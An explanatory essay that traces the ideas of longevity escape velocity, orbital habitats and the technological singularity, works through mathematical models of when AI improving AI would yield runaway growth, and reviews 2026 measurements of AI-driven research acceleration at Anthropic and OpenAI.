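# Longevity Escape Velocity, Orbital Habitats and the Technological Singularity as Long-Run Outcomes of Advanced AI

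## What the three scenarios claim and how automation is supposed to bring them about

Writers on the long-run future often predict longevity escape velocity, orbital habitats and the technological singularity for a civilisation in which AI does most of the research and runs most of the industry. Longevity escape velocity is reached when death rates at each age fall so fast that a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they grow older. An orbital habitat is a large structure in space that spins to imitate gravity and houses people permanently. The technological singularity is the scenario in which machines improve technology so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before and nobody can predict what follows.

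All three ideas are decades old, and only the singularity began as an idea about thinking machines. An argument about labour now links them. Skilled people are scarce, but AI might make their work as easy to copy as software, and much that is now too slow or too expensive would then become feasible.

### Where the ideas came from

The British statistician I. J. Good had worked out most of the idea of the singularity by the early 1960s. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a better one. He developed this into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Good called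 the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems and each round speeds up the next.

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for ever-accelerating progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) narrowed it to progress that produces intelligence greater than human. Without such intelligence, he thought, people would merely get a glut of technical riches. It could come from a freestanding AI, but computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

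The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill began working on orbital habitats in 1969, when he set his keenest first-year students some calculations about living in space and the results kept coming out better than he expected. *The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974) proposed pairs of cylinders about four miles across and sixteen miles long, turning once every two minutes, with alternating strips of land and window. The design modified one that J. D. Bernal had produced in 1929, according to The Public Domain Review's *Space Colony Art from the 1970s*. O'Neill planned to get 98 per cent of the first colony's 500,000 tons from the Moon and to use asteroids for later colonies. He mentioned automation only briefly, remarking that the work would suit machines well because a colony consists mostly of the same cables, fittings and window panels repeated thousands of times.

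The idea of escape velocity first appeared in a book review, *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004). He criticised a volume of essays on the economics of longer lives for never asking what would happen if death rates fell very fast. He compared ageing to walking off a cliff, where a weak jet pack delays the landing and a strong enough one carries the wearer upwards for good. A therapy that adds 30 per cent to healthy lifespan gives its first users about 20 more years, during which researchers can produce the next therapy. Ageing therefore doesn't have to be cured all at once, as long as new treatments keep arriving in time. De Grey's argument doesn't involve AI, and he put the required fall in death rates at about 10 per cent a year.

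The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied longevity to the singularity. Kurzweil (2001) ended *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by advising readers to "stick around". He argued that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year and would soon grow by more than a year every year, so most readers would live to see the singularity. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) predicted that AI-designed drugs would keep people alive through the 2020s, the most diligent people would reach escape velocity around 2030, and medical nanorobots would take over in the 2030s. In the mid-2040s, he expected the singularity to extend life further by letting people back up their minds.

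In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil used gains in average human lifespan, a looser measure than de Grey's. Average lifespan can rise by half a year every year while a seventy-year-old gains very little, for instance when fewer infants die. Escape velocity depends on how much the seventy-year-old gains, and by the 2024 extract Kurzweil was defining it by remaining life expectancy, as de Grey had.

### The argument from automation

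The modern argument begins with research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. People take decades to raise and train, whereas an AI system that can do a researcher's job needs only more computing power to do the work of a thousand, and AI systems keep getting better and cheaper to run. They estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms make each unit of computation roughly three times as effective each year, and improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another threefold. On their estimate, AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This adds little to overall growth while AI's share of the total is small. Once that share rivals the human one, total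 cognitive labour grows much faster, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Part of this has already happened. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems now produce original proofs of long-open mathematical problems. (Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, adds that he has so far failed to automate his own job.)

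Physical work comes next, because an AI that can do any remote job could also steer a robot. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. More important, factories can make robots, which removes a limit on growth. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, because there are not enough workers to staff extra factories. With robots to staff them, most output can go into building more capacity. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, Binder also calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with 2017 production methods and no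 new science. Its industry would be self-replicating, meaning that automated mines, factories and power plants could make most of the parts for more of themselves. The first doubling of the whole economy's output would take several years, though, because robots and machine tools are scarce now.

In this argument, faster research then leads to new medicines, perhaps including treatments for ageing, and to better robots. The robots build laboratories, chip plants and rockets, and eventually industry beyond Earth. Binder's numbers don't cover that last step, because his tables describe factories with roads, air, water and American suppliers around them, and a lunar smelter would have none of these.

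Progress could also slow at steps well before the Moon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an uneven speed-up, large in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning and simulation, and smaller in drug development, which requires slow experiments. Work that only people can do would also slow progress. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research has a ceiling even with unlimited computing power as long as some essential tasks still need humans, and those tasks come to set the pace. Binder accepts the same logic but finds the ceiling high. If people must do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. He guesses that machines will be able to do the remaining task by then. His argument depends heavily on that guess, which nothing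 in the production tables supports.

The two loops also run at different speeds. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and robot technology perhaps every one to four years, and each round of building robots with robots takes longer than a round of building AI with AI. If the argument holds, research should accelerate before industry does.

### Four shapes of growth

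Much of the disagreement about these scenarios concerns the shape of a growth curve. For example, three quantities could all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year, but grow differently after that. The linear one adds 1 every year. The exponential one doubles every year. The super-exponential one doubles, triples and then quadruples in successive years, so its percentage growth rate keeps rising.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
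|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

After one year, the exponential and super-exponential quantities are indistinguishable. After five, the super-exponential quantity is more than twenty times the exponential one, but it never becomes infinite.

Singular growth is a stronger condition, in which the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity doubles in a year, doubles again in the next six months, again in three months, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, at the end of which the formula gives infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general result for AI, which is that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time, the time one AI system needs to produce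 its improved successor, falls rapidly towards zero. Larger improvements per round are not enough on their own. People who use such models generally expect them to stop matching the world some time before the date at which they reach infinity.

Even Kurzweil's singularity is not singular in this sense, since he says outright that growth rates remain finite. His data on computers are super-exponential. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. His best-known figure, 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, needs only plain exponential growth. Let the rate of progress double every decade, credit each decade with the speed reached by its end, and the ten decades add up to about 20,460 years at the pace of 2000. (A smooth curve gives a little under 15,000, so the rounding is generous.)

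### What each scenario can do without

Longevity escape velocity can be reached through a steady exponential decline in death rates, in which they fall by the same percentage every year, provided the percentage is large enough and the decline continues. This does not require explosive progress, robots, space industry or self-improving AI. It does require treatments that work in people who are already old, and each new treatment must arrive before the benefit of the last one runs out. De Grey believed that repairing seven known kinds of molecular and cellular damage would be enough, and that doctors could extend the method indefinitely without further conceptual breakthroughs. If he was right, AI would mainly speed up work that biologists already understand. Otherwise, the scenario depends on AI to discover new biology, in a field where experiments are slow.

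Building orbital habitats requires cheap industry more than exceptional intelligence. O'Neill's plan used 1970s technology and a construction crew of 2,000 people, each putting up 42 tons a year, about the rate for building large bridges. He then assumed that one colony's workforce could build another in six years, so the number of colonies would grow exponentially, but at a modest pace. A superhuman intelligence might improve the design, but the plan mainly requires a lot of cheap labour, energy and transport, and robots of ordinary competence could supply the labour.

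The singularity, at least as now discussed, is the only one of the three scenarios that depends on AI improving AI. Each round of gains has to boost the next enough that progress keeps accelerating. Medicine is irrelevant to this, and robots matter mainly for building chips and power stations. Binder's economy, which doubles every year with no new ideas, would transform the world but would not count as a singularity by Vinge's definition. Vinge thought a singularity that went well would make immortality achievable, so it could produce the other outcomes as by-products. But they do not depend on it, and much of the case for habitats and longer lives would still hold if evidence showed that AI improving AI cannot keep accelerating progress.

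### Four claims in one prediction

A forecast such as "people will live in space by 2060" combines four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that physics permits the outcome, that someone knows a workable way to engineer it, that someone would have reason to pay for it, and that it will happen by a given date.

O'Neill separated the questions of physics, engineering and cost better than most. He calculated that steel cables could contain the air and support the soil of a cylinder 3.2 kilometres in radius. He offered his engineering plan as an "existence proof", a route that appeared to work but was not necessarily the best. He estimated that the first colony would cost $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the Apollo programme, and argued that it would repay this within a year or two by making the second colony cheaper. The earliest date he gave for the first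 colony was 1988.

The plan stalled over funding. Law recounts in *Where's My Orbital Habitat?* that NASA paid for a ten-week summer study in 1975 with O'Neill as technical director, and that the resulting designs reached national television two years later. Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the subcommittee that set NASA's budget, replied "not a penny for this nutty fantasy", and his committee withheld the $5 million requested for follow-up work. Proxmire objected to the price, which he put at hundreds of billions of dollars or more to house perhaps 20,000 people, and not to engineering details such as the steel cables.

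De Grey forecast a high probability of a striking result in mice within ten years if funders spent around $100 million a year on the work. He thought treatments for people would probably take at least 25 years and might take 100. Missing the ten-year date for mice would be evidence against the science only if the work had received that funding.

Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because automation confers such an advantage that a ban merely lets someone else get there first. Binder argues likewise that if one state's regulations keep robots out, the factories will move to a neighbouring state. This is a serious argument about motive, but it works only where each step rewards whoever takes it. AI development has mostly met that condition. Kurzweil describes it as millions of small advances, each with its own economic justification. A drug that slows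 one disease of old age would also find buyers long before anyone reached escape velocity. O'Neill's colonies lack such intermediate rewards. By his own account, a much smaller version would be little more than a renamed space station, unable to build the larger colonies that were supposed to make the programme pay.

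## When AI research on AI would produce runaway growth

Economists and computer scientists have written the feedback loop behind the singularity as an equation to find out when progress would accelerate and when it would die out. Their answers depend mostly on one number, which measures how much faster AI improves when the AI doing the research gets better.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. The usual model is

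dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the pace at the start and r measures the returns to better AI. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and if r is above 1, it more than doubles it. When A starts at 1, the solutions are:

- for r = 1, A = e^(kt)
- for any other r, A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r))

When r is between 0 and 1, the quantity in square brackets grows steadily and A grows as a power of time (as the square of time if r is one half). This is faster than linear growth but eventually falls behind any exponential. When r is above 1, the quantity in brackets shrinks and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), when A becomes infinite.

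With k at 0.5 a year, three values of r give these results:

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After a year the highest figure is only 5 per cent above the lowest, a gap that would be very hard to detect in real measurements of AI. The curves separate because each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before when r is 0.8, and about 13 per cent less time when r is 1.2.

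The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r. The singularity comes after 10 years if r is 1.2, 20 years if r is 1.1, and 200 years if r is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked through such cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and found that the singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1 but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" and found few if any defenders of the one that involves infinite progress. Some economists have ruled out exponents above 1 because nobody can acquire infinite knowledge in a finite time. Sandberg objected that a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. It can describe growth well for a long time and then fail when some force it left out becomes dominant.

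World population is a good example. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The economist Michael Kremer later explained such growth with a loop much like the one now proposed for AI: better technology supported more people, and more people invented more technology. Population growth fell below the curve in the 1970s, and the predicted date has now passed.

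### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r depends on two properties of research, both of which appear in a model by the economist Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, started from an awkward fact about industrial economies: they did not grow faster as their research effort expanded, although many earlier models implied that they should. The central equation of his alternative is

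dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers often pursue the same idea at the same time, so λ is usually lower. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

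The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the team finds the easy ideas first and its percentage gains shrink over time.

In this model, steady exponential growth requires ever more researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so population growth ultimately limits technological growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found a clear case in Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

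AI could supply those researchers without waiting for population growth. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. If AI does all the research, then L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this is the standard growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI labour from each improvement more than offsets the greater difficulty of the next one. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. If the values are swapped, r is 0.8 and growth gradually slows.

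The figures for Moore's law illustrate this threshold. Chip density has doubled more than twenty times since the early 1970s, so an eighteenfold increase in researchers means about 15 per cent more researchers for each doubling. If AI did the research, and each doubling let the same money run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty of the research. This calculation covers only the supply of ideas, but chips also need factories. AI software may have quite different values of λ and β.

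What A measures is also a problem. The model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, but nothing in it makes the AI more intelligent. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research into making itself smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is more critical of models that put everything into one measure of efficiency. In its own model, an explosion requires AI to become both cheaper at the tasks it can already do and able to do new ones.

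These views are compatible. Ord's lower bound applies once AI can do every part of the research. Before then, the tasks that still need people limit how fast the research can go.

### Several kinds of research at once

The model so far has one kind of research, which improves one thing. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a network of sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software.

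An example with invented numbers shows how two feedback loops can produce runaway growth together when neither would alone. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8 for both software and chips, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If only one of them improves, r is 0.7 and growth slows down. If both improve at the same rate, there is four times as much AI labour once each has doubled, and with λ at 0.5 this doubles the pace of research. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by 15 per cent with every doubling, as it does when r is 1.2 in the single-sector model.

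Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop, and they add an economic one, in which technology raises economic output and part of the extra output can pay for more research. In the equation above, that would mean letting C grow instead of holding it fixed. Their condition for explosive growth is that the two loops together outweigh the drag from diminishing returns. Progress can therefore accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find in every sector.

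They also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Some research tasks might be hard to automate and hold up the rest, but in the model this does not change the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The six-year figure rests on strong assumptions. It takes the full automation of software research as given and does not forecast when that will happen. It assumes that relationships calibrated to recent trends will continue to hold at speeds and levels of technology that nobody has observed. Reaching infinity also requires that growth never meet a ceiling. Like other models built on equations of this type, the model assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. The 5 per cent is more demanding than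 it may sound, because it applies to sectors where research can depend on laboratories, factories or clinical trials as well as on reasoning.

### Improvement in separate rounds

Ord mainly objects to that last assumption. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. A company trains a model, the model helps design its successor, and the successor contributes nothing until it is running.

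Even without rounds, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. Moravec found that the equation dA/dt = A(1 + log A) has the solution A = e^(e^t − 1). This is a double exponential, which overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. Squaring the factor (1 + log A) produces a singularity, with A reaching infinity at a finite date.

Ord gives a general test for a singularity. If capability A rises at a speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every gain from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the total is infinite, there is no singularity.

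Real research could follow an equation that produces growth between exponential and singular. Ord imagines AI researchers whose number grows in proportion to A and who each become slightly more productive as the others' discoveries accumulate. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form as early as 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. But in smooth models this range is very narrow, and a little more duplicated effort would push growth out of it.

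That range is much wider if improvements arrive in rounds. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of A = 1, the smooth version of the standard equation gives A = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite after one year. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each year, each round adds the square of the current level, and A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. A is only 2 after one year, when the smooth version reaches infinity, and it never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains finitely many rounds and each one adds a finite amount.

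A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a theorem with two conditions, which are both necessary and together sufficient:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, and it is the requirement that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.
- Capability must eventually exceed every finite level as the number of rounds increases. This is the boundlessness condition.

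Generation times can approach zero and still have an infinite sum, so approaching zero isn't enough for runaway growth. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite. But rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, and their sum has no limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.

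Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples. There is no singularity if the nth round takes 1/n years, even if it multiplies A by 2^A. But there is a singularity if the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, even if it adds only 1/n to A.

If A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in just over two years under the non-singular process. Under the singular process, A reaches infinity after about 100 years and seven months, but it has only just passed 420 eighteen months before that. So the theorem is a poor guide to how fast AI will be improving in any given year. Ord acknowledges that classifying curves by what happens at infinity may not apply neatly to a finite world.

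The theorem shows that any minimum length for a round, however short, prevents a literal singularity. Ord thinks there almost certainly is such a minimum. The feedback loops in AI research range from seconds, for changes to the software that surrounds a model, to months for better training methods and decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

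*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that a bigger improvement in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take increasing resources. If the gains per round grow quickly enough but the rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth is super-exponential without a singularity. Smooth power-law models cannot produce this outcome, but it is the default in Ord's model.

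Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, then 30 per cent, and so on, it would increase about 310-fold in a year. Anyone who assumed a power law would conclude that the measure would become infinite by some date, but it would remain finite however long the pattern continued.

### Solomonoff's doublings with a minimum time

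One of the earliest models of this loop, in the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, progress would be twice as fast and the cost would halve in two years. The cheaper computers would then run still more artificial scientists.

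How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on spending. They reach it after 4.62 years if society spends enough each year to buy, at the starting price, AI labour equal to the whole human computer science community. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving his equation exactly makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop of AI research on AI. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still considered growth of at least a hundredfold in about 11 years very likely.

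In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years.

Now suppose that designing, making and installing new chips always takes at least three months. The first four doublings are unaffected, because the fourth takes exactly three months. After that, the two versions separate:

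| Computing speed | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| Infinite | 4 | never |

Once the doubling time reaches its three-month minimum, computing speed doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold increase. The percentage growth rate then stops rising, so growth is exponential. By year ten, speed is about 540 million times its starting level, compared with 32 times if each doubling had continued to take two years.

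The simplified version also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each one needs 1.5 times as much as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, and the singularity moves from year four to year eight. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and there is no acceleration. This is the earlier condition that λ must exceed β, with λ equal to 1.

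Moravec (1999) found a similar threshold in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, which produces a singularity once computers do the research. He then decided this was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. If it grows as the square of knowledge, for example because the number of computers and the power of each both rise with knowledge, the singularity returns. Both of his equations treat research as a smooth process, so a minimum generation time would remove the singularity here too.

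Ord expects any intelligence explosion to resemble the right-hand column of the table. Progress would start as an exponential at the speed of human research. It would become super-exponential while automation shortened the rounds, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally level off. The exponential stages require each round to improve AI by a constant percentage. If each round added only a constant amount, progress would settle into linear growth.

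Ord still thinks the process could be dangerous even if AI only sped up research tenfold and left the shape of the curve unchanged, because a decade of progress would arrive every year. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he thought AI improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still found one credible.

### Ceilings on capability

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow. Ord also lists six kinds of ceiling on how high it can go.

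The most distant limit is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and it could not predict every chaotic system.

Available resources set a lower ceiling. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, much more slowly than an exponential. Sandberg makes the same point about material growth but thinks it is less clear that knowledge has to stop growing. The physical limits on storing information are very loose, since a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre could hold up to about 10^43 bits.

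Present technology may have limits well below these. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network could use computing power far less efficiently than some unknown kind of algorithm. Training data also lacks much of what people know, especially what they cannot easily put into words. Progress might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that starts the process.

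Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop far short of perfect rationality, at a level that could depend on the starting system. People who write about intelligence explosions often assume that the process would stop only at perfect rationality.

The usual way to put a ceiling K into the exponential model is to subtract a second term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is 1 per cent of the ceiling K, the second term reduces growth by only 1 per cent. When A is half of K, it halves growth, and when A reaches K, growth stops. Early data therefore contain almost no information about the height of the ceiling, even though it affects how long growth can last. A ceiling a million times above today's level leaves room for about twenty doublings, which would take five years at three months each. A ceiling ten times above today's level would end the same process in under a year.

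### How the choice of measure changes the curve

All these equations treat capability as a single number, but nobody agrees on how to assign it. For example, Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength in chess, are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The progress of a chess program that gains 400 points every decade can therefore be correctly described as linear growth in its rating or exponential growth in its odds.

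Claims about acceleration are ambiguous in the same way, because progress in AI can be super-exponential on one scale and not on another, even when both scales rank every system in the same order. Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that two measures agree on whether there is a singularity as long as neither can increase without limit while the other stays bounded.

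Many reasonable pairs of measures fail that test. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 10 per cent of its tasks, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent over ten months. The average number of tasks per mistake starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the system stops making mistakes. The singularity exists only in the second measure. Similarly, an early description of black holes had a singularity at the edge that physicists later removed by changing coordinates.

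This matters for METR's "time horizon", one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates it for each AI system based on how long people need for the tasks the system can complete. Ord points out that the time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per mistake. If it became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at that kind of computer work, however long the task. It could still be worse than a person at learning from experience or having original ideas.

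## What measurements and critics say about an AI takeoff

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies released data that bear on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR staff examine its internal records, and OpenAI published a measure of how well its models have predicted text since 2022. Progress sped up sharply at both companies. It is much less clear whether progress would keep accelerating if they stopped adding researchers and chips, which is the case described by the exponent r in the growth equation.

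### Anthropic's faster progress

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on test scores, staffing, computing power and the use of AI. The main public measure in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

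Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The starting date may matter too. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The first such models came out in September 2024, so METR's baseline includes some slower months before them, which makes the recent pace look faster.

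METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training.

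Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached a similar estimate of the speed-up, just below two, in the private version of its August risk report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. This is only modest support, since both estimates come from the same company's data.

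These numbers can't be used to calculate r directly, because much besides AI capability changed over the same period. In the growth equation, which assumes that nothing else changes, the percentage growth rate rises with capability only if r is above 1. If the growth rate doubled while AI software became seven times as efficient, for example, r would be about 1.36. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. A single jump in the share of research that AI can do would also double the growth rate once, even if r were below 1. Generation time can't be worked out from an annual rate of improvement either, because a few large rounds and many small ones can add up to the same gain.

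### OpenAI's prediction errors

OpenAI's data measure log-perplexity, also called loss, which is more basic than test scores. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to everything that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

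The figures cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last of these models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

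This is surprising, because researchers normally expect the opposite. In the standard scaling laws, loss has a floor that no model can get below, and the gap above the floor shrinks as a power of the resources used in training:

loss = floor + a/X^b

X combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, and a and b are positive constants. If X grows by a constant percentage each year, the gap shrinks by its own constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. For the yearly drops to get seven times larger, X must have started growing much faster, or OpenAI must have changed its methods or data in ways the old scaling law doesn't cover.

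The graph cannot show which of these happened. A larger training run, a better algorithm and better data all reduce loss, and only some of those gains come from AI doing research. The steep part also covers less than a year, and loss had dropped suddenly before. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. At the pre-2026 rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years.

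Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because companies train models further after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares publicly downloadable reasoning models that have the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch index rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best publicly downloadable reasoning models overall. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the loss figures capture only about half of their progress.

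OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. At the rate since February, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, so this forecast is unusually easy to check.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself
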